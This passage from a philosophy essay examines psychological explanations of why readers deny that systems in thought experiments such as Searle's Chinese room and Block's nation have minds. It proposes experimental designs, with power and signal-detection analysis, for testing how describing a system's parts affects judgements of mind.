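The cues in this model so far are things like eyes and movement, and don't include explanations of how a system's parts work. Adleberg connects such explanations to the model through the cue of interactive behaviour, which she takes to be behaviour that obvious physical causes don't explain. On her account, people classify a thing as an agent when they need to do so to make sense of what it does. A push would explain the movement of a shape that glides across a screen in a straight line at a constant speed, and people who watch films of such shapes tend not to talk about mental states. She thinks that a description of the man and his rule book likewise explains the Chinese answers, so the reader never sees the room as an agent or feels inclined to think it conscious.

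Adleberg's argument requires a strong version of the AGENCY model, in which seeing something as an agent is *necessary* as well as sufficient for an inclination to ascribe consciousness to it. If it were only sufficient, a reader who didn't see the room as an agent could still come to think it conscious in some other way. In 2010 Arico described the joint paper, which was then unpublished, as claiming only sufficiency, though he accepted both claims himself. The published paper makes both claims, with some hedging. Björnsson and Shepherd quote it as saying that there will typically be a "quick, automatic inclination" to ascribe conscious states only if people categorise the thing as an agent. This doesn't cover slow, deliberate judgements, which people have time to make when they read several pages of Searle.

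It is also possible that describing the parts has no effect on readers' judgements. Searle's room has no eyes and does not move. Readers might not be inclined to ascribe a mind to it because it lacks these cues, whether or not they know about the rule book. If so, describing the same room from outside would make little difference, but describing a talkative robot with an expressive face might make readers much more inclined to ascribe a mind, even if they knew exactly what was in its head.

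Adleberg also discusses a case with plenty of cues, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. If it turned up in her local coffee shop, she would feel a strong pull to see it as an agent, but would conclude that it wasn't conscious because she believes that robots are mechanisms. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think that it was conscious. In this case, knowledge of a mechanism overrides an inclination that has already arisen, whereas Adleberg thinks that in the thought experiments the inclination doesn't arise. Response times could in principle separate the two processes, because people who have to overcome an inclination should be slower to deny that the system is conscious.

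### Agents that people think cannot feel

Robots are a problem for the model more generally. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people ascribe a fair amount of agency but very little experience to a robot, and the reverse to a frog. Arico and his co-authors reply that the survey measured a much more demanding kind of agency, including self-control, planning and morality, and that a frog easily counts as an agent in their minimal sense. This reply accounts for the frog but doesn't explain why people deny experience to a robot that moves and responds.

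Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, examines this difficulty through a robot called Jimmy, which has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and moves coloured boxes when instructed. Sytsma and Edouard Machery had reported in 2010 that people with little or no training in philosophy tend to agree that Jimmy sees red but deny that it feels pain or anger. One later version also had a face with changing expressions on a monitor, and people still granted it sight and denied it pain. According to the AGENCY model, cues such as Jimmy's movement, interaction with objects and facial expressions should incline people to ascribe pain as well as sight.

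Fiala, Arico and Nichols answered that people do have the inclination, but that slower reasoning overrides it, since everyone in our culture "knows" that robots have no minds. If so, people should also deny that Jimmy sees. Fiala et al. tested this by letting participants choose from several statements, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green" or "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green", compared with 16 of 28 who read about Timmy, a human doing the same task. Fiala et al. suspected that people in the earlier study had agreed that Jimmy saw red only because they had no other way to say that it had registered the colour.

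Sytsma finds the figures for Timmy suspicious because Timmy is a normal human who picks the right box, yet only 57 per cent of participants said that he saw green and 50 per cent that he detected it. Something about the list of statements apparently made people reluctant to agree with them. In four new studies, Sytsma made the statements more uniform, changed their order, and finally removed the one about detecting. The proportion who said that Jimmy, the robot, saw rose from 42 per cent in the first study to a clear majority in the last. Björnsson and Shepherd are less impressed, and describe the responses for the robot as hovering around 50 per cent.

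Sytsma leaves open that the AGENCY model is true, because it is about quick inclinations and his participants could take their time. In other studies, he and Machery prompted people to think harder, once by giving them a printout that was hard to read, and most still said that Jimmy saw the colour. Limiting the model to quick inclinations defends it but makes it less relevant to philosophy, because readers of thought experiments can take their time too. If reflection leads people to grant a robot sight and deny it pain, reflection could also lead them to deny that the Chinese room understands anything.

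Björnsson and Shepherd tested whether people link agency with consciousness when they are not rushed. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it probably had a conscious mental life. The average was 4.17 when the machine's mechanisms could produce different behaviour from identical inputs, and 2.54 when they were deterministic. They found some evidence in a further study that the effect depended on beliefs about things like free will and deliberate choice.

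Another of their comparisons bears on Turing's suggestion. Some participants read that scientists knew all the machine's mechanisms in detail, and so could usually predict and control what it did. Others read that the scientists had the same knowledge but could not predict what it did. The average consciousness rating was 3.22 in the first group and 3.72 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So telling participants that a machine was predictable did not clearly lower their ascriptions of consciousness. Turing might have objected that these participants had not found out the machine's rules for themselves.

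### Thinking about objects and thinking about people

Adleberg also draws on brain imaging to argue that mechanical thinking gets in the way of thinking about minds. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, scanned people while they solved two kinds of problem. The social problems were stories about someone with a false belief and films of a man and a woman in an emotional discussion, followed by questions about what the characters thought or felt. The mechanical problems were films demonstrating principles of physics and short texts adapted from science puzzles. In one text, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and immediately slams on the brakes. Will the flare land in front of the snowmobile? (It will, if we ignore the air, because it keeps the forward speed it had when it left the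 gun.)

During the social problems, activity rose above its resting level in the default mode network, which includes regions along the brain's midline, and fell below it in the task-positive network, which most attention-demanding tasks activate. The pattern reversed during the mechanical problems. Jack and colleagues interpret this as mutual inhibition between the two networks. In *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, Kubit and Jack (2013) later applied this idea, which they called the *opposing domains hypothesis*, to the right temporoparietal junction (rTPJ), which researchers had linked both to attention and to thinking about other people.

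Activity in the default mode network drops below its resting level during physics problems, but more evidence is needed to show that one network actively suppresses the other. If the problems merely made no use of the default mode network, one might expect its activity to stay at the resting level. But according to Case Western Reserve University, where the research took place, a resting brain cycles between the two networks, and someone lying idle in a scanner may well spend part of the time thinking about other people. Activity could then fall below the resting average simply because a physics puzzle interrupts these thoughts.

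Suppose that one kind of thinking does inhibit the other. Adleberg compares the two to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power source, so the detector can't register infrared light while the microphone is on. But a person who knows that the detector is off has no reason to say that there is no light. Readers of the Chinese room often say that there is no understanding, many of them with confidence. Inhibition can explain this denial only if we also assume that readers mistake the absence of a signal for a negative result.

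The snowmobile puzzle shows that people needn't make this mistake. In the puzzle, a driver steers, fires a gun and brakes. Solving it means treating these actions as events that affect a flare, and people may not think about the driver's mind for a few seconds, but nobody concludes that the driver has no mind. Jack and colleagues asked people about the mental states of characters or the behaviour of objects, but never whether an object had a mind, so their results cannot show whether mechanical thinking changes the answer to that question.

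Timing is another problem, because a reader of Searle works through the rules before being asked to judge whether the room understands. Since that question is about a mind, considering it might switch the reader back to social thinking. The inhibition could lower the judgement only if it outlasted the explanation that caused it. It is also unclear which network the thought experiments would engage, since several are largely about people, and picturing a bored student in a stadium is rather unlike working out where a flare will land.

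Jack and colleagues consider two reasons why such inhibition might have evolved. It could help us predict things, since we would make mistakes if we expected a pool ball to change course because it wanted to reach the pocket. They prefer the second explanation, that it helps us separate beings that deserve moral concern from objects we may use as we like. If they are right, mechanical thinking might affect some mental ascriptions more than others. Theriault and Young (2014) distinguish an intentional stance from a phenomenological stance, which involves attributing emotional experience to others, and argue that we need the phenomenological stance to account fully for moral concern. A parts description might therefore make people less willing to say that Davis's robot is in pain, but still willing to say that it knows where the door is. Adleberg applies the imaging results to mental states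 in general, which would then be too broad.

### The simplicity intuition

Barnett (2008) proposes a cause unrelated to how a system behaves. He starts from the judgement, which he expects everyone to share, that a pair of people cannot itself be conscious, even though each person is. He then considers five possible reasons why this seems so obvious, which Adleberg lists as number, nature, relation, structure and simplicity.

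Barnett considers and rejects several explanations of why a pair of people doesn't seem conscious. Having too few parts cannot be the full explanation, because adding more people doesn't seem to help. Another explanation might be that people are already conscious and nothing conscious can consist of conscious beings, but a pair of carrots seems no more conscious than a pair of people. Barnett also sees no reason why two people could not stand in the right relation to each other, whatever that relation turns out to be. Nor does a lack of structure explain the intuition, since the pair still doesn't seem conscious when we think of it as an organised whole rather than a mere collection. Barnett argues that combining these explanations doesn't help either. He is left with the *simplicity intuition*, which is that we ordinarily conceive of a conscious being as not composed of other things.

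Leibniz held that whatever perceives really is simple, whereas Barnett proposes only that we conceive of conscious beings as simple, which is compatible with their having lungs and neurons. When you talk to a friend, you don't usually think of her as an assembly of organs. A description of a system's parts makes you think of it as an assembly, and on Barnett's account that is enough to make it seem unconscious, even if the description explains nothing. A bare inventory of the Chinese room, listing a man, a book and some baskets of symbols, should therefore make the room seem as unconscious as a full account of how they produce the answers would. Adleberg's account implies that the inventory would have less effect, because it leaves the room's behaviour unexplained.

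The elimination is not very secure, because it relies throughout on Barnett's own sense of what seems conscious and works only if his list of possible sources is complete. Under the AGENCY model, another possible source is that a pair of people doesn't usually act as a unit. The two friends on the bench, for example, can walk off in different directions. Barnett could reply that acting together is one more relation that a pair might have. But if the right relation is as intricate as the one between the two halves of a brain, hardly anyone can imagine two people standing in it. Someone who tries will probably keep picturing the friends on the bench and judge them instead.

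Adleberg's main objection is that people readily ascribe mental states to some things that obviously have parts. She relies on a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres, who made films in the style of Heider and Simmel but replaced each single shape with a group of shapes that moved together. For comparison, they also made films in which the groups stayed still or moved in straight lines at a constant speed. Viewers of the first films ascribed intentions and desires to the groups. When asked how many characters were in the film, they tended to count each group as one, so they were apparently not ascribing a separate mind to each shape.

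However, viewers may have seen each group as a single object with gaps in it, much as we see a dotted line as one line. Adleberg acknowledges this possibility, and Bloom and Veres left open what would happen with a swarm whose members moved relative to one another. If viewers did see single objects, the films are no evidence against Barnett's view, and the fact that viewers counted each group as one character would fit it. The films also share a limitation with Heider and Simmel's, since viewers ascribed desires and intentions, whereas Barnett's claim is about consciousness. People can ascribe a desire without ascribing consciousness, as when they say that a committee wants a decision by Friday.

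Adleberg's other example is the candlestick in *Beauty and the Beast*. It seems conscious when it dances with the feather duster, while an ordinary candlestick on a table does not, although we think of both as simple. The AGENCY model can explain the difference by the dancing. The simplicity intuition can't, but the example doesn't contradict it, because Barnett claims only that a thing must seem simple to seem conscious, not that everything simple will. Both accounts might be correct, if people ascribe consciousness only to things that seem to act for themselves and also seem to be one thing.

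### What each account predicts

A brain resembles the systems in the thought experiments, and most people believe its owner is conscious. But a brain on a laboratory bench has no eyes and does not move, so on the AGENCY model it should not trigger a quick inclination to ascribe experience, even in a neuroscientist who is convinced that brains produce experience. *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism* (Fiala, Arico and Nichols, 2012) uses a model of quick and slow processes to help explain why people find dualism attractive and why physical explanations of consciousness always seem to leave something out.

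A neuron-by-neuron description should also make the brain seem composite and engage mechanical thinking. If people became less willing to ascribe experience after reading one, the result would fit all the accounts above about equally well. But it would count against the more ordinary explanation that readers have learned something relevant, because learning how neurons work gives them no new reason to doubt that a healthy person feels pain. Moving groups and still objects are more useful for telling the psychological accounts apart, as the table shows. It lists Adleberg's version of the AGENCY model separately because only her version gives explanations a role.

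| Account | Group of shapes that moves as a unit | Object that stays still | Brain described neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENCY model | Quick inclination to ascribe experience | No quick inclination | No quick inclination, because the cues are missing; reflection may still lead to an ascription |
| Adleberg's version | The same, unless viewers learn what makes the shapes move | No inclination | Little or no inclination, because the description explains the behaviour |
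| Opposing domains | Depends on whether viewers think about goals or about forces | No clear prediction | Less thought about experience during the explanation; no clear prediction about the judgement afterwards |
| Simplicity intuition | No ascription if the group seems composite; an ascription is possible if it seems to be one thing | An ascription is possible, but the account doesn't predict one | No ascription while the reader thinks of the conscious being as made of neurons |
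| Learning something relevant | No ascription on reflection, since viewers know that they are watching a cartoon | No ascription without some evidence of a mind | No drop, since readers already know that people with working brains have experiences |

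## How to test for an effect of presentation

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to read either the outside or the inside description of Searle's Chinese room, then asks them whether anything in the room understands Chinese. The two groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the texts. But only the inside description mentions a rule book and a man copying shapes. Many people who read the outside description may have pictured a bilingual clerk, who would understand Chinese, in which case the two groups would have been judging different systems.

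### Added information and changed presentation

Describing a system as interacting parts can tell readers something new about it, or it can direct their attention to things they already know. Either can produce a presentation effect, but only the first gives readers new evidence, which may be a good reason to change their answer. An experiment on thought experiments like Searle's needs to separate the two, which random assignment alone doesn't do.

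Survey researchers often face this problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly chose which people read that the country was a democracy. In the simplest version, people learned little else about the country, and those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. The groups differed on all ten background beliefs measured. So if people were less willing to attack a democracy, the reason might have been that they thought it was an ally.

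Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to treat the scenario as a general one did not help. Stating the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences on those points, but people still made different guesses about its region and religion. The best remedy was a story in which luck decided the form of government, so readers had little reason to infer the country's wealth from it. In the story, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The bullet hits either his head, and the army takes over, or his shoulder, and the democracy survives.

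Someone who reads about Searle's rule book may similarly infer that the room is slow, or that it couldn't answer an unexpected question. An experimenter can state the room's speed and the range of its conversation, but can't anticipate every inference. There is also no obvious equivalent of the bullet. An experimenter could say that the room's owners print a user's guide and an engineer's guide, and toss a coin to decide which one each person gets. That would stop people from wondering why they got the engineer's guide, but they would still learn what is in the room.

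It is worth preventing people from wondering why a description is worded as it is, because the choice of words can be informative even when it adds no facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings information equivalent only if the choice between them supports no relevant inference. Beef that is 75 per cent lean is also 25 per cent fat, but a shopper who sees it labelled "75 per cent lean" might reasonably infer that beef usually has more fat.

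In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 people a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. The researchers then asked which sex was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had most influenced the answer. Among people who did not mention the sentences comparing girls and boys, 77 per cent chose boys after the first version and 35 per cent after the second. People who scored higher on a separate test of noticing such hints in wording were more likely to follow them.

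A philosopher who describes a rule book for several pages may also be hinting that there is nothing more to the room. An experimenter could check this by asking people at the end what they think the writer believes about the room. If the text describing the inside changes those answers too, people may be deferring to the writer.

### The same text with different pictures

Adleberg proposes a test in which everyone reads the same mechanistic description of the Chinese room, close to Searle's own. One group also sees pictures of the man consulting his instructions, and the other sees the room from outside, perhaps as it communicates with Chinese speakers. People then accept or reject a series of properties, as in Arico and colleagues' two-second task. Some properties are simple conscious states, such as "feels pain", and others are non-mental, such as "can speak". Adleberg would repeat the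 test with the nation of China, the robot full of little men, Leibniz's mill and Swampman.

Adleberg predicts that people who see the outside will ascribe conscious states much more often, and that they will take longer to reject one because they must overcome an inclination to ascribe it. She acknowledges that the shared text may shrink the difference but expects some of it to remain, since even people who think humans are mechanisms ascribe consciousness to each other. She did not run the study, and nobody seems to have published a version of it since.

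Asking about non-mental properties would be a useful check. If people who saw the outside were also more willing to say that the room can speak, the pictures would have changed their beliefs about what it does. The people in the pictures could also affect the answers. The inside view shows a man, whose eyes and purposeful movement are cues that lead people to see an agent, according to the AGENCY model. The outside view shows people talking to the room as if it were worth talking to. A fairer pair might show a clockwork arm turning pages inside and slips of paper passing through a slot outside, with nobody in either picture.

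If the two groups gave the same answers, it could be because pictures don't matter, or because the text had already lowered everyone's answers so far that the pictures could make no further difference. A third group that reads only an outside description would show how much the text lowers answers. The experimenter could also replace the pictures with a task. After reading the same text, one group would work out which rule the man should use next, while the other would write the room's next reply to a friend. Both groups would have the same facts about the room but would think about it differently for a few minutes.

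### A crossed design

An experiment that uses only the Chinese room or only Block's nation has a further weakness, because readers who ascribe less of a mind to the system when it is described as interacting parts might be responding reasonably to learning how it works. A more informative experiment would also describe an ordinary person both as a whole and as interacting parts, since readers already know that she has a brain.

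An experiment could test for this effect with six groups of readers. Three groups read about Anna, who cries out when a door closes on her hand, pulls the hand away, and later talks about it as any adult would. The other three read about the same thing happening to an artificial body that the citizens of a nation control by radio. For each system, one group reads only about the incident and serves as a baseline. A second group also reads an outside description, which follows Anna or the body through the rest of the afternoon without mentioning any new abilities. A third group reads about the incident and then an inside description of the same length, which follows the signals from Anna's hand through nerve cells to her muscles, or from the body's sensors through the citizens' radios to its motors.

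Without the baseline, nobody could tell whether the inside description lowers ascriptions or the outside description raises them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) included one in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting the programs behind chatbots as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone rated the programs on 40 mental capacities. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than those who saw none, so that video must have raised them. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but each also had its own section. The companion video's section described the programs as having agency and intentions, so viewers may have given higher ratings simply because they believed that description.

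The outside description of the nation would also differ from Anna's however it was worded, because everyone knows that a nation consists of people. The description can leave out how the citizens work, but readers will still know that they exist. If Barnett is right that anything with obvious parts seems unconscious, the nation should get low ratings even when described from the outside, and the inside description should make little further difference.

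People must also accept what the story says about behaviour. After the main questions, the experimenter could ask how quickly the hand moved and whether Anna or the body could hold an ordinary conversation. If people in the inside group think the nation took an hour to react, they are judging a different system. Excluding everyone who gets this wrong would be risky, because the inside description might make more people doubt the story, and those left in that group would then be unusually trusting compared with the other groups.

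It is better to vary the suspected cause directly. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen propose experiments that give some people information about a possible intermediate cause and withhold it from others. Half of each group could read that the hand moved within a fifth of a second. If the inside description lowered ascriptions of mental states only among people who had not read this, those people had probably imagined that the nation was slow.

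The experimenter should ask about understanding, belief and pain separately, since a description might affect judgements about one and not the others. The experimenter could ask whether Anna understands questions about her hand, whether she believes that the door could hurt her again, and whether she felt pain when it closed. For the nation, each question would have to make clear that it is about the whole system and not the individual citizens.

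Small differences in wording can also matter. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, criticise a comparison between a corporation that "is feeling upset" and one that "is upset about the court's recent ruling". Only the second sentence gives a reason for being upset, and that alone may make it sound more natural. When they moved the reason to the sentence with "feeling", people no longer preferred the sentence without "feeling".

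People may also say that something has a belief without thinking that it really does. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that in Dennett's framework, someone can use beliefs and desires to predict a robot's behaviour without holding that it really has them. Researchers could therefore ask participants whether the nation really believes that the door is dangerous or whether this is just a convenient way of talking. Otherwise, if an inside description only made people speak more literally, it could look as though it had changed their view of the nation.

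### An invented result

Suppose people rate how likely it is that the system felt pain, from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly). The table below gives invented average ratings and leaves out the baseline groups.

| System | Outside description | Inside description | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Nation | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Gap between the systems | 2.8 | 2.8 | |

The inside description lowers the rating by 1.2 points for both systems, so the gap between Anna and the nation stays the same. But a thought experiment leads us to compare people as we ordinarily know them, from outside, with a nation that we know from inside. That difference is 6.6 minus 2.6, or 4.0 points, and the difference in description accounts for 1.2 of them.

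The other 2.8 points could have many causes. Sytsma and Machery object to comparing groups with individuals because the two differ in behaviour and organisation as well as in what they are made of. They recommend giving both systems equivalent descriptions, but concede that people might still assume the two have different abilities. People may doubt, for instance, that the nation's body would limp or lose sleep. This objection applies much less to the 1.2-point drop, which comes from comparing each system with itself.

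The drop in Anna's rating is more revealing than the drop in the nation's. If the nation's rating alone had fallen, the reason might have been that people had learned something relevant about the nation, such as that each citizen follows simple instructions. It is harder to see what they could have learned about Anna. They might have begun to suspect that she was a robot, so the experimenter should ask whether they thought she was an ordinary human being.

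### Order and comparison

In the design so far, each person reads one description of one system. The experimenter could instead ask each person to rate both Anna and the nation under both descriptions. Some people give high ratings to everything, and comparing ratings from the same person removes this source of variation, so the study needs fewer people.

People who read the inside description first still know about the citizens and their radios when they read the outside description. Adleberg argues that the first description matters most. Readers of the Swampman story first meet him as a collection of particles, so they don't easily see him as conscious later, when he is chatting with Davidson's friends. If she is right, the inside description should lower ratings more when it comes first. People who read both versions may also guess the purpose of the study and try to be consistent or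 to help the researchers.

A reasonable compromise would be for each person to read about both systems but in only one of the two ways. Half would read about Anna first and half about the nation first. Anna's obvious pain might make the nation's seem more doubtful by comparison, so the experimenter should also analyse the first ratings separately, since the second system can't have influenced them.

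### The ends of the scale

A scale from 1 to 7 can hide an effect when ratings are already near the bottom. Suppose that switching from the outside description to the inside one lowers the average pain rating from 6.6 to 5.4 for Anna and from 1.6 to 1.2 for the nation. The description would seem to matter much more for Anna, but the nation's average could not have fallen by more than 0.6 points, because the lowest possible rating is 1. Averages can be this low in practice. When Sytsma and Machery asked how natural it sounds to say that a corporation is eating a burrito, the average was 1.2.

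The top of the scale causes the opposite problem, because people who are certain that Anna felt pain and people who merely think it very likely may both choose 7, which would hide a modest loss of confidence. The experimenter could use a small pilot study to choose questions whose ratings fall nearer the middle. Even then, calling the two drops equal assumes that a drop from 6.6 to 5.4 means the same as a drop from 3.8 to 2.6, which is far from obvious. Statistical models that treat the ratings as ordered categories avoid that assumption, although they make others.

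### Several scenarios

An experiment with one story per condition can show only that those particular stories produced different answers. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe a 2007 study by Nichols and Knobe on moral responsibility in a universe where earlier events determine everything. When the question was abstract, 86 per cent said nobody there could be fully responsible for their actions. When it was about Bill, who burns down his house to kill his family and be with his secretary, 28 per cent said he was not fully responsible. But Bill's story is horrifying as well as concrete, so the difference might come from the emotion it arouses. Nichols and Knobe suspected this, and also compared a shocking crime with tax cheating.

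The experimenter should write several incidents for each system and describe each incident from both inside and outside. If four incidents gave drops of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 points, the effect would seem fairly general. Drops of 0, 0, 0.6 and 4.2 points have the same average, but they suggest something odd about the last text.

Using more scenarios also makes it more likely that a study will find an effect by chance. Two systems, three questions and three pairs of descriptions give eighteen comparisons. Even if the descriptions made no difference, on average about one comparison would reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Researchers can guard against this by registering their main prediction and analysis before they collect data. Sytsma and colleagues report that this is increasingly common in experimental philosophy.

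### Sample size and results that are not significant

Chen and colleagues aimed for at least 90 people in each group, which would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. Holmes and colleagues aimed for 300 per group and said that similar studies usually have about 100.

The crossed design needs more people when it tests whether a description affects one system more than another, because it then compares two drops in ratings, each with its own sampling error. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the drops, an experimenter needs about twice as many people per group as to detect a single drop of that size. If the difference is only a quarter of a standard deviation, the experimenter needs about eight times as many as for that single drop.

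Suppose the invented results came from 100 people in each group, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5. The 1.2-point drop for each system would have a margin of error of about 0.4, so ratings would clearly have fallen. The estimated change in the gap between Anna and the nation would be zero, with a margin of error of about 0.6. The inside description might therefore have widened or narrowed the gap by half a point, so the results would not show that the gap had stayed the same.

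Sytsma and Machery asked 48 people, in two groups, how natural it sounded to say that a corporation "is depressed" or "is feeling depressed". The averages were 4.1 and 4.0, and the difference was not close to significant. They calculated that the study had a 76 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. For a medium effect of half a standard deviation, the chance would have been only about 40 per cent. The result counts against the large difference they were testing for, but a true difference of up to about 0.8 points in either direction would fit the data.

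An experimenter who wants to show that a description makes no important difference should decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant. If that is 0.3 points, the whole range of plausible values for the difference must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. If the range extends beyond those limits, a non-significant result does not settle whether the description makes an important difference.

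### Telling minds from non-minds

Even a clear drop in ratings could mean either that people have become worse at recognising minds or that they have become more cautious about attributing a mind to anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists often use to study perception and memory, measures the two separately. It needs cases with agreed answers, such as healthy adults and dogs as systems with minds, and thermostats and printers as systems without them. People read about each system, described either as interacting parts or from the outside, and say whether it has a mind.

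Suppose that after outside descriptions, people say yes to 90 per cent of the minds and 40 per cent of the non-minds. After inside descriptions, they say yes to 60 per cent of the minds and 10 per cent of the non-minds. With 100 cases of each kind, people given inside descriptions would miss 30 more minds but raise 30 fewer false alarms, so they would get 150 right either way.

In the theory, each case gives the person some amount of evidence for a mind, and the person says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Minds give more evidence than non-minds on average, but the amounts vary, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *response criterion*, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A person with a negative criterion says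 yes easily, while one with a positive criterion needs more evidence.

To calculate both, the experimenter converts each percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, called its z-score. The z-score of 50 per cent is 0, that of 90 per cent is about 1.28, and that of 40 per cent is about −0.25. By symmetry, 10 per cent gives −1.28 and 60 per cent gives 0.25. If H is the proportion of minds that people call minds, and F is the proportion of non-minds that they call minds, then:

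d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| Description | Minds called minds | Non-minds called minds | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 90% | 40% | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51 |
| Inside | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ +0.51 |

People discriminate equally well with both descriptions, and only their criterion has moved. If the inside descriptions had led people to say yes to 60 per cent of the minds and 40 per cent of the non-minds, d′ would have fallen to about 0.5, meaning that people had become much worse at telling minds from non-minds. If the rates had been 90 and 10 per cent, d′ would have risen to about 2.6, presumably because knowing what is inside a printer helps people to see that it has no mind.

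The name "response criterion" can be misleading because it suggests that people started demanding more evidence of a mind. The percentages would be the same if their threshold did not change but every system, whether a dog or a printer, seemed less like a mind by an equal amount once they had read about its parts. The calculation can show that a description affected judgements of minds and non-minds alike, but not whether people became stricter or the systems began to look different to them.

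It also can't be applied to the cases that philosophers disagree about. Suppose 60 per cent of people ascribe pain to Block's nation after the outside description and 30 per cent after the inside one. We can't tell which group did better without knowing whether the nation feels pain. Block chose the nation because it is so unlike dogs and printers, so an experimenter can't safely assume that people judge it about as well as they judge those.

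## Experiments that compare groups, robots and duplicates

Researchers have run many experiments on which things people believe have minds, but most compare different systems, such as a corporation and a person, a robot and a student, or a hamster and its copy. These experiments measure the difference between two systems' ratings, like the one between Anna and the nation in the invented results, and not how much describing either one as interacting parts lowers its rating. They are still relevant because they show how strongly people's answers depend on which mental state is ascribed and on the wording of the sentence that ascribes it.

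### Corporations that intend but do not feel

The closest everyday equivalent to Block's nation is a corporation, which is also made up of people. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states to it that philosophers usually regard as phenomenally conscious, such as feeling excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square. The other five attributed beliefs, intentions and decisions, such as intending to release a new product in January. Sytsma and Machery report that average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 for the sentences about experience and from 5.2 to 6.6 for the others.

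Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will say a group believes and intends things, but not that it has experiences. They attributed this to what a corporation is made of, since they thought a corporation could have a state that works much like a feeling. As an example, they imagined Microsoft with a department that monitors cash flow. When cash runs low, the department warns the others, which stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Knobe and Prinz argued that the company's resulting state has much the same causes and effects as depression, or at least resembles depression as closely as a company's "intentions" resemble a person's.

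Sytsma and Machery doubt that anyone imagines such a department on reading that Acme is depressed. People may just notice that a corporation can't smile, laugh or wag its tail. To see how much this might explain, they gave the ten sentences to 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh and gave another 22 students sentences about behaviour. Sentences about things that only individuals do, such as walking the dog, averaged between 1.2 and 2.0, while those about things that companies do, such as suing a competitor, averaged between 6.2 and 6.7. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" got 2.0 from the 22 students, and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" got 1.9 from the 51, who may have rejected it because they could not imagine a corporation having trouble sleeping.

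This explanation is plausible for depression and joy, but less so for imagining a purple square, which involves no typical behaviour. The sentence about the square still averaged only 1.6 in Pittsburgh. Sytsma and Machery could reply that people who imagine a square can usually describe it, while a corporation can do so only through its staff.

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, writes that the difference between experiences and other mental states disappeared in later studies with better designs. That seems too strong, because in Pittsburgh the sentences about experience averaged between 1.6 and 4.0 and the others between 5.6 and 6.5, a difference as clear as before. Only the apparent effect of the word "feeling" in sentences about being upset disappeared. Knobe and Prinz's averages were 5.3 without the word and 1.9 with it, but after Sytsma and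 Machery moved the mention of the court's ruling to the sentence with "feeling", the averages were 3.0 without the word and 3.9 with it. They made the same change to the sentences about regret, though "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely grammatical and would probably sound weird whatever people thought about corporations.

Reuter describes an experiment in which Arico (2010) varied the two factors separately. The sentences were about either McDonald's or a man named Donald, with or without the word "feeling", and with or without the court's ruling as a reason. Including "feeling" made no difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but including the reason made a substantial difference. People also found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset, mainly when the sentence gave no reason.

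Arico's result is closer to a presentation effect than the comparison of experiences with intentions is, because the wording changed the ratings while McDonald's stayed the same. But the extra words explain what the company is upset about, not how it works. They may also have helped people see what being upset could amount to in a company, such as preparing an appeal.

One of Sytsma and Machery's texts does describe a company through its parts. In it, a stockbroker named John defines depression as a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to reflect and change plans. He says the company, Acme, is in this state and explains why using the same cash-flow department that Knobe and Prinz had imagined at Microsoft. Students who read this text rated both "is depressed" and "is feeling depressed" at about 4, roughly two points higher than the other students had rated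 the sentence about getting depressed on its own.

Here ratings were higher after an account of the parts, the opposite of what Adleberg would predict. The comparison is loose because the students and the sentences differed, and John had also supplied a convenient definition. Sytsma and Machery suspect that the students took him to be redefining the word and were more or less willing to go along with it. Still, describing the parts could make people more willing to ascribe mental states, since someone who cannot see how a company could be depressed may find it easier after learning which department does what.

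### An enchanted chair

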